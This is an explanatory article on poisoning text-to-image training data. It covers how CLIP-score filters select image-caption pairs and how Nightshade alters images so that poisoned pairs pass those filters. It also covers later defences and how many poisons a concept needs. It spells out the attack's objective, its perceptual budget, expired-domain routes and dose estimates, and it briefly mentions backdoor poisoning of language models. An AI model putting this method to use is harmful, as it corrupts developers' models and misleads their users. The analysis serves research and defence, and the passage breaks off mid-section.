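# Text-to-image poisons that pass CLIP-score filtering: Nightshade, related tools and the filters meant to stop them

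## How image-caption datasets are filtered by CLIP score

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Qwen-Image generate pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. They learn to connect words with images by training on hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs. That is too many captions to write by hand, so developers take images from the web along with whatever text the websites attached to them. Because much of that text has little to do with the picture, developers automatically score how well each image matches its text and discard the low-scoring pairs. They usually do this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021.

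Anyone who can put images on the web can get them into a training set. Data poisoning uses this access to teach the model something false, for instance that "dog" goes with pictures of cats. A matching score should catch the crude version, which pairs photographs of cats with captions about dogs. But researchers have also built pairs that appear to match and still damage the model. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes such pairs as a defence for artists and other image owners, who otherwise have only opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices that a model trainer can ignore. For the developer, the same pairs are contaminated data, and whether they reach the training set depends first on the filter.

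### From a web page to a candidate pair

Suppose a blogger posts a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a sofa. The page's HTML contains an image tag with the file's address and, optionally, alt text, which browsers show when the picture fails to load and screen readers read aloud to visually impaired visitors. Here the alt text is "brown dog asleep on sofa". Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the public web since 2008, copies the page in one of its roughly monthly snapshots of about 3 billion pages.

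LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, started from those snapshots. Its software, as described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), searched Common Crawl's metadata for image tags with alt text, detected the language of the text, and downloaded each picture from its original address. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. The dog photograph passes these checks, but so do many pairs with useless text, because alt text is often search-engine spam or an incoherent string of keywords, and no step so far compares it with the picture.

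### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, which gives N real pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. Training raises the similarity of the vectors in the real pairs and lowers it in the mismatched ones.

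The method multiplies each image's similarities to all N captions by a learned scale factor, then converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to its true caption. The method repeats the calculation from each caption to all N images and averages the losses from the two directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

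The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With f for the image encoder and g for the text encoder, the CLIP score of an image i and a caption t is

score(i, t) = f(i) · g(t) / (‖f(i)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

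Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. The dog photograph has the vector (1, 0, 0), and the filter discards every pair that scores below 0.28. The blogger's caption has the vector (0.31, 0.95, 0). Its length is almost exactly 1, so the score is 0.31 and the filter keeps the pair. If the blog's software had filled in "cheap flights this weekend" instead, with the vector (0.12, 0.99, 0), the score would be 0.12 and the filter would discard the pair.

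A score of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, so even the good caption points in a very different direction from its picture. This is consistent with CLIP's training, which only requires the true caption to score higher than the others in the batch and sets no absolute level of closeness. The cut-off is therefore a convention that somebody has to choose. Very different captions can also have the same score. A caption with the vector (0.31, 0, 0.95) scores 0.31 against the photograph, just as the blogger's caption does, although the two captions are nearly at right angles to each other. Likewise, quite different images can have the same score against a given caption.

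### Choosing the cut-off

For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3, a threshold they chose after human inspection, and kept 413 million pairs. They did not report what share they had discarded. For LAION-5B, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for captions in other languages, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. According to the LAION-5B paper, this step removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of the dataset.

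LAION's filter was fairly imprecise, even though it removed ninety per cent of pairs. It computed scores with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged in the LAION-5B paper that a larger version might have let through fewer unrelated pairs and removed fewer good ones. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found no connection between image and caption in 3.7% of them, typically because the original image was no longer available.

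*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compared filters in a controlled experiment instead of judging them by eye. The team collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, fixed the training code and the amount of computation, and varied only the filter. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on each filter's output and tested it on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph. The largest model scored 72.3% on ImageNet when trained on the unfiltered pool, 75.5% with LAION's rule, and 76.4% with the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score, computed with the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The best result, 79.2%, came from combining the top 30% with a second filter that kept only images resembling those in ImageNet. The team released the 1.4 billion pairs that passed both filters as DataComp-1B.

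The benchmark gave developers a reason to filter by rank, keeping a fixed share of the pool instead of every pair above a fixed score. An absolute cut-off does not carry over from one CLIP version to the next. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of DataComp's filtering, puts the boundary of the top 30% at 0.281 under ViT-B/32 and at 0.243 under ViT-L/14. A pair that scores 0.26 under both would fail with the first model and pass with the second. Gadre and colleagues judged filters by the performance of CLIP models trained on the filtered data, so their figures do not directly measure what helps a text-to-image model.

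### What developers of image generators do now

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes seven stages of filtering. The early stages remove broken files, duplicates, offensive material and blurred or badly exposed pictures. The third stage checks whether image and text match, and divides the data by the origin of the caption: raw captions from websites, new captions written by a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and produces text), and a fusion of both. The raw captions are the ones an outsider can write, and the team runs them through two CLIP-type models, Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2, to remove mismatches. The report gives no cut-off for either model. The team keeps raw captions because they contain names that its captioning model hasn't learned, such as those of plants and cartoon characters.

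Other developers apply the same idea with different strictness. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), which presents a smaller image generator, uses a threshold of 0.20 with a multilingual CLIP. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) includes text-image alignment checks among its filters and makes filtering stricter as training moves to higher resolutions. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline for synthetic training images, makes a CLIP-score cut-off optional. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of mostly fine-tuning quality, filters its generated images more strictly. It found that automatic scoring models often missed subtle mismatches, so it used a vision-language model with a reasoning mode to inspect each pair. Together with a filter for visual appeal, this removed about 70% of the pairs.

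The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) argues for less filtering. Its team merged several public datasets and removed only duplicates and AI-generated pictures, which cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. In an early trial, the team had also filtered images by size, brightness, watermarks and similar properties. The model trained on what remained did worse on most measures, and its score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. None of those extra filters used CLIP, so the trial is not evidence against CLIP-score filtering. Some of the MOSS-Image data had also already passed LAION's old CLIP-score cut-off, because about 1.2 billion records come from Re-LAION-5B, which *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes as a cleaned version of LAION-5B, issued after the discovery of links to suspected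 child abuse material.

In a further departure from older practice, when an image has both a web caption and a machine-written one, MOSS-Image's training uses the machine-written one 80% of the time. This usually replaces an attacker's text, but it leaves the attacker's image in the dataset and makes the captioning model a target.

### What the generator learns from a pair

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models, which process image-caption pairs differently from CLIP. An image encoder, usually part of a variational autoencoder, compresses the picture into a much smaller block of numbers called the latent. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors. The denoiser, by far the largest part (20 billion parameters in Qwen-Image), learns to produce latents that match a text. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

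The Qwen report gives the training rule in a form that many recent models share. Write x₀ for the latent of the dog photograph, x₁ for a block of pure random noise of the same size, and h for the text encoder's output on "brown dog asleep on sofa". Training picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two blocks:

xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

The denoiser receives the mixture xₜ, the number t and the text vectors h, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the picture, x₀ − x₁. The loss is the squared distance between its prediction v and the true direction:

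loss = ‖v(xₜ, t, h) − (x₀ − x₁)‖²

After enough training steps on enough image-caption pairs, the model can generate a new picture from a user's prompt. It starts from pure noise and changes the noise in small steps, following the direction it predicts at each one.

The CLIP score determines whether the pair is used in training, but it isn't part of this rule and has no influence after that. The denoiser learns about "dog" from x₀, the output of the generator's own image encoder, which is a different network from the CLIP encoder that scored the photograph. An image can therefore get a high CLIP score with a dog caption while its latent resembles that of something else. Nightshade exploits this by shifting an image's features while leaving its appearance almost unchanged.

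A developer can train a model from scratch, starting with a denoiser whose weights are random, or continue training a finished model on newly collected pairs. Continued training is cheaper. Shan and colleagues put the training of the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000, and list versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as updates of earlier ones. Companies such as NovelAI and Scenario.gg continue training public models on their own data. Some developers still train from scratch, as the MOSS-Image team did in 2026. Poisoned pairs can enter the training data in either case.

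### Poisoned pairs and the limits of the score

A CLIP-score filter measures how well the text fits the picture in each image-caption pair, scoring every pair separately. A poison works through the combined effect of many pairs on the model, which these separate scores don't measure. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering out poisons, observes that "quality and malicious training influence are different targets". Irrelevant cues can also affect the score. Words visible in an image can raise it, and Maini and colleagues found that in about a fifth of their 500 LAION pairs, such words were the only connection between picture and caption.

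Shan and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary internet user who can place a small number of image-caption pairs where a trainer will collect them. The attacker chooses both the images and the text, and can use an open-source text-to-image model to prepare the images, but has no access to the trainer's model, code or computers. Earlier attacks on diffusion models had assumed some control over the training process. The attacker aims to corrupt a target concept such as "dog", so that prompts containing the word produce images of a destination concept such as "cat".

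In a mislabelled-pair attack, the attacker pairs cat pictures with dog captions. These pairs resemble the toy example that scored 0.12, and a working CLIP-score filter ought to remove most of them. A poison whose picture still looks like a dog to CLIP resembles the example that scored 0.31. Raising the cut-off is a poor defence against this kind of poison, because a stricter filter removes the worst-matching pairs first and a well-made poison matches its caption well.

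An attacker may be able to avoid CLIP-score filtering, because LAION distributes links to images rather than the images. Whoever controls an address can change the picture after LAION has scored it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M by spending $60 on expired domain names. They recommended publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image alongside its link, as Gadre and colleagues did for DataComp.

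### Measuring a filter against poisons

Judging a filter requires counting the clean pairs it flags as well as the poisons it catches. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs, 10 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 8 of the poisoned pairs and 50 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned pairs it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, is 8 out of 58, or about 14%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean pairs it flags, is 50 out of 990, or about 5%.

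The same filter can look very different depending on which of the three figures is reported. Because poisons are rare, even a small false positive rate can lower precision by flagging more clean pairs than poisons. At the size of LAION-5B, a false positive rate of 5% would remove nearly 300 million clean pairs, even if the dataset contained no poisons.

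## How Nightshade makes a poisoned pair look correctly captioned

Shan and colleagues start from the mislabelled-pair attack and then build Nightshade, which aims for the same effect without the visible mismatch.

### Cat pictures captioned "dog"

To make mislabelled pairs, an attacker combines captions that mention the target concept with pictures of the destination concept. For example, the attacker keeps the caption "brown dog asleep on sofa" but replaces the blogger's photograph with one of a cat. In training, x₀ is now the latent of a cat, while h still encodes words about a dog, so the loss falls when the denoiser, given the dog caption, steers the noise towards a cat. One such pair has hardly any effect, but enough of them change what the model draws for "dog".

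The damage comes from the mismatch between picture and text, which the CLIP score also measures. If CLIP gives the cat photograph the vector (0.48, 0, 0.88), the photograph scores 0.15 against the blogger's caption, whose vector was (0.31, 0.95, 0). That is far below the cut-off of 0.28. The attacker could rewrite the caption to match the picture better, but a pair whose caption is less about dogs teaches the model less about them.

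Some mislabelled pairs will still get through. A cat asleep on a sofa fits most of the words in the caption, so it would probably score higher than a cat in a tree. But *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), reviewing poisoning attacks on image generators, describes mislabelled pairs as more likely to be detected and filtered, and contrasts them with "clean-label" attacks such as Nightshade, which keep image and text consistent.

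### Choosing the captions and the anchor images

Nightshade keeps the accurate caption on a photograph of a dog but alters the photograph so that the generator's image encoder computes features like those of a cat, though no cat is visible. The attacker builds the poisoned pair in three steps, beginning with a collection of ordinary image-caption pairs related to the target concept.

The attacker starts by selecting captions. A text encoder turns the word "dog" and every caption in the collection into vectors. The attacker ranks the captions by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for "dog", then draws the required number at random from the top of the ranking. "Brown dog asleep on sofa" would rank higher than "Man reads newspaper while his dog waits outside the bakery", which is mostly about other things. The random draw makes it harder for a defender to repeat the selection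 and work out which captions the attacker used.

In the second step, the attacker prompts an open text-to-image model with "a photo of a cat", once for each poison. The generated pictures of the destination concept are called anchor images, and the poisoned photographs will imitate their features. If the destination were an artistic style, the attacker would request a painting in that style. The anchors stay on the attacker's computer and never enter anyone's training set.

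A simple prompt tends to produce a prototypical cat, centred and easy to recognise. Photographs from the web would include cats half hidden under furniture, seen from behind or dressed in costumes, all with different features.

### Changing the photograph

The third step takes the real photograph that belongs to each selected caption and pairs it with one anchor. An optimiser then searches for a perturbation that brings the photograph's features close to the anchor's without visibly changing the photograph. Write s for the photograph of the sleeping dog, a for the anchor image of a cat and δ for the perturbation, a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values of s. The optimiser looks for the δ that minimises

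‖E(s + δ) − E(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(s + δ, s) − p, 0)

E is the image encoder of a text-to-image model that the attacker has access to. E(s + δ) and E(a) are the features of the altered dog image and the cat image, and the first term is the squared distance between them. The smaller this distance, the more similarly the model represents the two images.

The second term limits how much a person would notice. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images through the features of a neural network trained to recognise objects. The LPIPS distance is 0 for identical images and larger for images that look more different. The perceptual budget p is the largest distance that adds no penalty, and Shan and colleagues set it at 0.07. The expression max(…, 0) is zero for changes within the budget and equals the excess for larger ones. The weight α determines how heavily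 that excess counts.

A toy calculation with three features shows how the two terms work against each other. Let the dog's features E(s) be (4, 1, 0) and the cat's features E(a) be (0, 3, 2), so the squared distance between them starts at 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. One perturbation moves the dog's features to (1, 3, 1), which reduces the squared distance to 2. Its LPIPS distance of 0.06 is within the budget of 0.07, so there is no penalty and the total is 2. A stronger perturbation reduces the squared distance to 1 but has an LPIPS distance of 0.09. With α set to 100, the excess of 0.02 adds 2, for a total of 3. The optimiser therefore selects the weaker perturbation, which has the lower total.

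Because the budget is a penalty rather than a hard limit, the optimiser can exceed it slightly if doing so moves the image's features far enough towards the target's. Unlike a simple cap on each pixel, LPIPS also accounts for context, so it can allow a change in a dog's fur that would stand out on a blank wall. The method is slow for image editing. Shan and colleagues took 94 seconds on average to make each poison on a single Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card.

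The attacker now publishes the altered photograph with its original caption. A visitor to the page sees a brown dog asleep on a sofa and a caption that describes it correctly. Suppose the perturbation has moved the photograph's CLIP vector only from (1, 0, 0) to (0.99, 0, 0.14). The score against the caption is still 0.31, so the filter keeps the pair. During training, the generator's encoder turns the photograph into a latent close to that of a cat, so the denoiser learns nearly the same wrong association as it would from a mislabelled pair.

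| Pair with the caption "brown dog asleep on sofa" | What a person sees | CLIP score in the example | What the latent resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Dog | 0.31 | Dog |
| Mislabelled pair | Cat | 0.15 | Cat |
| Nightshade pair | Dog | 0.31 | Cat |

The table shows the ideal case, but with a budget as small as 0.07, the optimiser may move the latent only part of the way from dog to cat.

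### Why the pairs should agree with one another

Nightshade uses plain captions and plain pictures of cats so that as few poisoned samples as possible can outweigh the clean pictures of dogs in the training set. Each training example pushes the denoiser's weights in a direction given by its gradient. Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary web data push in conflicting directions. One caption describes a dog on a beach and another gives the opening hours of a kennel, while the photographs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background. As a result, one example partly cancels what the model learned about "dog" from another.

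Nightshade's pairs are more consistent with one another. Their captions concentrate on the target concept, "dog", and their image latents all lie near that of a prototypical cat, so most of the pairs shift what the model associates with "dog" in the same direction.

In an idealised case, if 100 examples each push with strength 1 in exactly the same direction, the combined push has strength 100. If the directions are unrelated, most of the pushing cancels out and the total is typically around √100, or 10. Clean photographs of dogs fall somewhere between these cases, because they vary but all show dogs. The attacker's advantage is therefore smaller than ten to one and depends on how varied the clean data are.

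In the analysis behind TraceGuard, Li and colleagues derive a related condition that links a poison's strength to how often its pattern occurs and whether the gradients of the examples carrying it reinforce or cancel one another. Their derivation is a first-order approximation, and they tested their method on image-text matching models and models that generate text from images. Their work therefore supports the reasoning but does not test Nightshade.

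Shan and colleagues' own experiments also provide only indirect evidence. Nightshade needed far fewer samples than the mislabelled-pair attack, which is consistent with the argument. But the two attacks differ in both their captions and their images, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. Agreement among the poisons also has a drawback for the attacker, because many examples that train a model towards the same error may leave a pattern across the dataset, which TraceGuard is designed to detect.

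### The source pairs had already passed a CLIP filter

Shan and colleagues took their ordinary image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. They left out LAION-Aesthetic, a subset selected for visual appeal, to avoid images that the models under test had probably been trained on. Every pair in LAION-5B had passed LAION's CLIP-score filter, so the poisons began as pairs that were well matched by CLIP's measure, and the perturbation only had to preserve the match.

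This makes Nightshade's success against CLIP-score filters less surprising, and it also limits how far the result carries over to artists. An illustrator who applies Nightshade to a new drawing has no guarantee that the accompanying text matches it. The drawing may have only a title or a file name, or no text at all, and if the match is poor before the perturbation, it will generally still be poor afterwards. A CLIP-score filter would then discard the drawing, as it would any other badly captioned picture. That is a good outcome for an artist who only wants to stay out of training sets, but the poison never reaches the model.

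The perturbation may make a pair fail LAION's filter even if the pair passed it before, since a pair with an original CLIP score of 0.285 was barely above the cutoff.

### Why the perturbation might spare CLIP

CLIP receives the altered pixels too, so the perturbation could have lowered the score as well as shifting the latent. In Shan and colleagues' tests, a CLIP-score filter was much worse at detecting Nightshade's poisons than mislabelled pairs. They say this is likely because models that judge alignment use different image encoders from models that generate images, so a perturbation computed to mislead one kind won't necessarily mislead the other. The low detection rate alone doesn't establish this hypothesis.

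The way the two kinds of encoder learn makes the hypothesis somewhat more plausible. To match the photograph with its caption, CLIP needs to detect the dog and the sofa, but it can ignore most of the fine texture. The encoder in a latent diffusion model has to preserve enough information for a decoder to rebuild the picture. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training loss for such an encoder. The main part of this loss measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images, both pixel by pixel and with LPIPS, so fine detail that is irrelevant to a caption can affect it considerably.

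A first-order approximation makes the idea more precise. For a small perturbation,

E(s + δ) ≈ E(s) + J_E δ and f(s + δ) ≈ f(s) + J_f δ

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, and J_E and J_f list how much each feature of E and f changes when each pixel value changes. Nightshade selects δ so that J_E δ points from the dog's features towards the cat's. Its objective does not include J_f. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 pixel values, which leaves a lot of room for changes that affect one encoder strongly and the other weakly. This linear argument shows only that the separation is possible, because deep networks are far from linear.

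But different encoders can't be the whole explanation, because generators also differ from one another. When Shan and colleagues made poisons with one text-to-image model and trained another on them, the attack success rate fell but stayed above 70%. Poisons made with Stable Diffusion XL, one of the four models, transferred best, and the team suggests that its features generalise better. If perturbations transfer between generators but have little effect on CLIP, the cause must be something the generators share and CLIP lacks. The generators' training on reconstruction is a reasonable candidate.

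Quite different images can have the same CLIP score against a caption, so the photograph's CLIP vector could move some distance without changing its score. A stable score is all the attacker needs, because the pair still looks well matched, but it doesn't show that CLIP's representation of the photograph stayed the same.

### Later evidence on the two encoders

Lee and colleagues ran the best test of the generator's side of the explanation by replacing Stable Diffusion's encoder with a version they had trained further. They trained it on 100,000 images, with perturbations designed to make the reconstructions as bad as possible while changing pixel brightness by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The encoder learned to give altered images nearly the same latents as the unaltered ones. A second part of the loss kept its latents for clean images close to the original encoder's, so that the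 existing denoiser could still use them.

The team then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images that included Nightshade poisons. They counted an attack as successful when a generated image had a CLIP score below 0.25 with its own prompt. The attack worked with the standard encoder even when poisons made up a small share of the data. With the hardened encoder, its success rate stayed low at every share they tried, and also with 100 poisons whose perturbations reached 15 steps of brightness, which is clearly visible. In one example, a model with the hardened encoder kept drawing cakes after training on poisons meant to turn cakes into cars.

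This is good evidence that Nightshade works through the generator's image encoder, since changing that part was enough to block most of the effect. Lee and colleagues limited the perturbations by pixel value instead of by LPIPS, so their poisons differ from those in the original paper. An attacker with a copy of the hardened encoder could compute new perturbations against it.

An encoder can evidently resist small perturbations and still support good reconstruction. In the same experiment, the hardened encoder did slightly better than the original on three of four measures of reconstruction on photographs from the COCO dataset, and slightly worse only on LPIPS, at 0.15 against 0.14. This weakens the argument that encoders are easy to mislead because they need to preserve fine detail. The weakness that Nightshade exploits may come from how developers have trained these encoders so far, and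 they may be able to remove it.

*Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) also separates an image's appearance from its latent, by hiding the features of a copyrighted picture inside an image that looks like something else. Its experiments use textual inversion, which teaches a finished model a new word from a few example images. The disguised images resembled their harmless base images but had very different latents, and models that learned from them could reproduce the hidden content. One attempt to hide *The Sunflowers* in a sketch of a house on a white background failed. The paper doesn't use Nightshade's objective, but it supports the general idea that a generator can learn something from an image that a viewer can't see in it.

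CLIP can still be misled. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes perturbations directly against CLIP encoders, including single patterns that work on many different images, and finds that they carry over to other models. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does something similar to the vision-language models that write training captions. It is therefore too simple to say that Nightshade's poisoned pairs look correctly captioned because CLIP attends only to high-level content. Small changes can shift CLIP's output considerably when they are optimised to do so, but Nightshade's objective does not include this aim.

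In December 2025, Martin, Chan and Ma examined the perturbations themselves in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They made four versions of each of nine artworks: clean, treated with Nightshade, treated with Glaze (a related tool that protects an artist's style), and treated with Nightshade and then Glaze. They ran all 36 images through LightShed, a model that detects and removes such perturbations, and recorded its internal features.

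When Martin and colleagues projected the features onto a two-dimensional map, images grouped mainly by what they showed, with clean and Nightshade versions forming separate subgroups within each group. LightShed's encoder responded most strongly to the perturbations in its second and third layers. In the fourth and fifth layers, where features are more abstract, many channels responded little or not at all, although some differences from the clean images persisted. The researchers conclude that Nightshade changes an image's features without displacing its overall content, and they suggest this is why detection models can still recognise the objects in a treated image.

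That picture fits the explanation that the encoders differ, but it is weak evidence for it. LightShed learned to suppress an image's content and reconstruct its perturbation, which is quite different from matching pictures with captions or rebuilding them, so we can't tell from its features how far Nightshade moves CLIP's vector or a generator's latent. Nine artworks are also a small sample. A direct test would run the same treated images through both CLIP and a generator's encoder, and compare each shift with the distance between real dogs and real cats in that encoder.

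Martin and colleagues also looked for structure in the perturbations without using LightShed's features, in a separate set of 42 illustrations and 3D renderings. A frequency analysis, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns at different angles, showed that Nightshade's changes follow the directions of the edges and shading already in the picture. Random noise would have spread more evenly. This may help explain why people overlook the changes, and it gives a detector a regular pattern to learn.

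Their second method is less convincing. It blacks out one patch of the clean image at a time and measures the average difference from the treated image, assuming that large differences mark places where the perturbation depends on the picture. But inside a blacked-out patch, the difference is the brightness of the treated image, which is usually much greater than the perturbation. The maps therefore mostly show which parts of the picture are light. Martin and colleagues found that the maps for a softly shaded cube were nearly identical for every tool and followed the lighting.

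## How many poisoned pairs corrupt a concept

A single Nightshade pair makes almost no difference to a model that trains on hundreds of millions of others. Shan and colleagues report in their abstract that fewer than 100 such pairs can control what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, draws for a given prompt. So few can be enough because most of a dataset has little to do with any one word. A model learns hardly anything about dogs from pictures of bridges and wedding cakes, so poisons for "dog" compete mainly with the clean dog pictures.

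### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which they describe as a set of 600 million image-caption pairs. "Dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000 pairs. The team also counted captions with related words, because those pairs also affect what the model learns about dragons. They judged how related two words are by the straight-line distance between their vectors from CLIP's text encoder, using the distances between synonyms as a guide. Including related words raises the share for "dragon" to 0.104%, or about 624,000 pairs.

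More than 92% of the concepts in the dataset each appear in under 0.04% of the captions. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity, and it explains why the total size of a dataset is a poor guide to how hard it is to poison. An attacker who wants to corrupt "dragon" competes only with the pairs for that concept, roughly one in a thousand, and most concepts are rarer.

Sparsity reduces the number of clean pairs that a poison must compete with, but that number can still be large. If dragons appear in one pair in a thousand, a dataset of 624 million pairs contains 624,000 dragon pairs, and a dataset ten times larger with the same share of dragons contains ten times as many.

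### How the team measured success

In their experiments, Shan and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of captioned web images. They also continued training three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2 (SD-V2), SD-XL and DeepFloyd, each on 100,000 clean pairs plus the poisons.

The Nightshade team attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects such as dogs and boats and 30 were artistic styles such as cubism and anime. After each attack, they prompted the model for the target concept and judged the pictures in two ways. A CLIP classifier chose the best label for each picture from the list of objects or styles, and the attack counted as successful if the classifier chose anything but the target. They also asked 185 people to rate on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described the picture,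 and counted the two lowest ratings as successes.

Neither method requires the picture to show the destination concept. If a model poisoned to draw cats for "dog" draws an unrecognisable animal, the attack still counts as a success. An attack success rate of 85% therefore means only that the model usually fails to draw a dog, not that the attacker fully controls its output. The classifier also made mistakes on unpoisoned models. It recognised the right concept in 92% of their pictures, so these models would have an attack "success rate" of about 8%.

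### The counts for a single concept

The clean data for the model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 pairs related to each concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs gave a success rate of 77% by the CLIP classifier and 82% by the human ratings. Adding 1,000 raised the rates to 92% and 98%.

The three finished models had already learned each concept from almost a million clean pairs on average, yet corrupting them took only slightly more poison. An update with 750 mislabelled pairs made them fail about 85% of the time, and 1,000 pairs raised the rate above 90%. Earlier training evidently gives a model little protection, and the mixture of clean and poisoned pairs in the latest update matters more.

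Nightshade needs fewer poisoned pairs. In the main results, 50 pairs produced a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. Shan and colleagues got higher success rates in a separate experiment on SD-XL, which tested whether damage spreads to related words.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs for the concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pairs, training from scratch | 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (people) |
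| Mislabelled pairs, training from scratch | 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (people) |
| Mislabelled pairs, continued training | 750 | About 85% |
| Nightshade, main results | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade, main results | 200 | Over 84% |
| Nightshade on SD-XL, experiment on related words | 100 | 85% |
| Nightshade on SD-XL, experiment on related words | 200 | 96% |

The paper reports success rates of both "over 84%" and 96% with 200 poisoned pairs. Both can be true, since the lower figure is a minimum and the experiments may have used different concepts. Still, with a gap of up to 12 points, a single success rate for Nightshade is best read as an average over concepts and models that respond differently. The ratio between the two attacks is more stable, with Nightshade needing between a tenth and a fifth as many pairs as mislabelling.

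### What "under 100 samples" depends on

An update of 100,000 pairs contains few pictures of any particular thing. Shan and colleagues put the frequency of "dog" at about 0.1%, so the update would hold about 100 clean dog pictures. An attacker could match that number with 100 poisoned pairs, and even 50 would make up about a third of the update's training data on dogs.

The headline figure is therefore correct for the experiment, but it doesn't mean that 100 pictures can outweigh the hundreds of thousands of dog pictures in a full-sized training set. A developer who updates a model on 10 million pairs would include about 10,000 clean pictures of dogs. If the attacker had to match those one for one as well, the attack would need 10,000 poisoned pairs.

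Poisoned pairs may not need to match the clean pairs in number, however. With the model they trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data related to the target concept and recorded how many Nightshade pairs it took to exceed a 90% success rate. The number rose in proportion to the clean data, and on average the attack succeeded once the poisoned pairs amounted to 2% of the clean pairs related to the concept.

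Applying that ratio to a full-sized dataset is an extrapolation, but it gives a more useful figure than 100. With 624,000 clean pairs for "dragon" and related words in a set of 600 million, 2% comes to about 12,500 poisons. The result depends on the size of the dataset, which is uncertain. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes LAION-Aesthetics as 120 million pairs, and LAION has released several versions with different quality thresholds. If dragons are equally common in the smaller version, the number of poisons falls to about 2,500.

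Nobody has tested whether the 2% rule holds at this scale. The experiment behind it used a model trained on about a million pairs, and the rule doesn't fit the paper's other results very closely. Two per cent of 2,260 clean pairs is 45 poisons, which should give a success rate above 90%, but in the main results 50 poisons gave only 70–80%. For an update with 100 clean dog pairs, two poisons would be enough under the rule, which is hard to believe. The ratio probably stops being informative below some minimum number of pairs.

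One graphics card could make 12,500 poisons in just under two weeks, at the 94 seconds each that Shan and colleagues needed. Getting them all into a dataset is harder. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 would have given an attacker control of about 41,000 of LAION-400M's images, but the attacker could not have changed the captions. If those captions mention dragons and related things at the usual rate, only about 43 of the images would be useful.

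Language models appear to behave differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding clean text does little to counteract the 250 documents. A larger image dataset, however, contains more correctly captioned dragons, and each one counteracts the poisons. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, so the language-model result is no reason to expect that 100 Nightshade pairs would suffice at any scale.

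### A smaller effect in a later experiment

Ding and colleagues, from the same University of Chicago group as Shan, published results that allow a rough check on the low doses. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs and counted a generated picture as correct if its CLIP score with the prompt exceeded 0.236. They set this threshold so that 90% of the undamaged model's pictures would pass.

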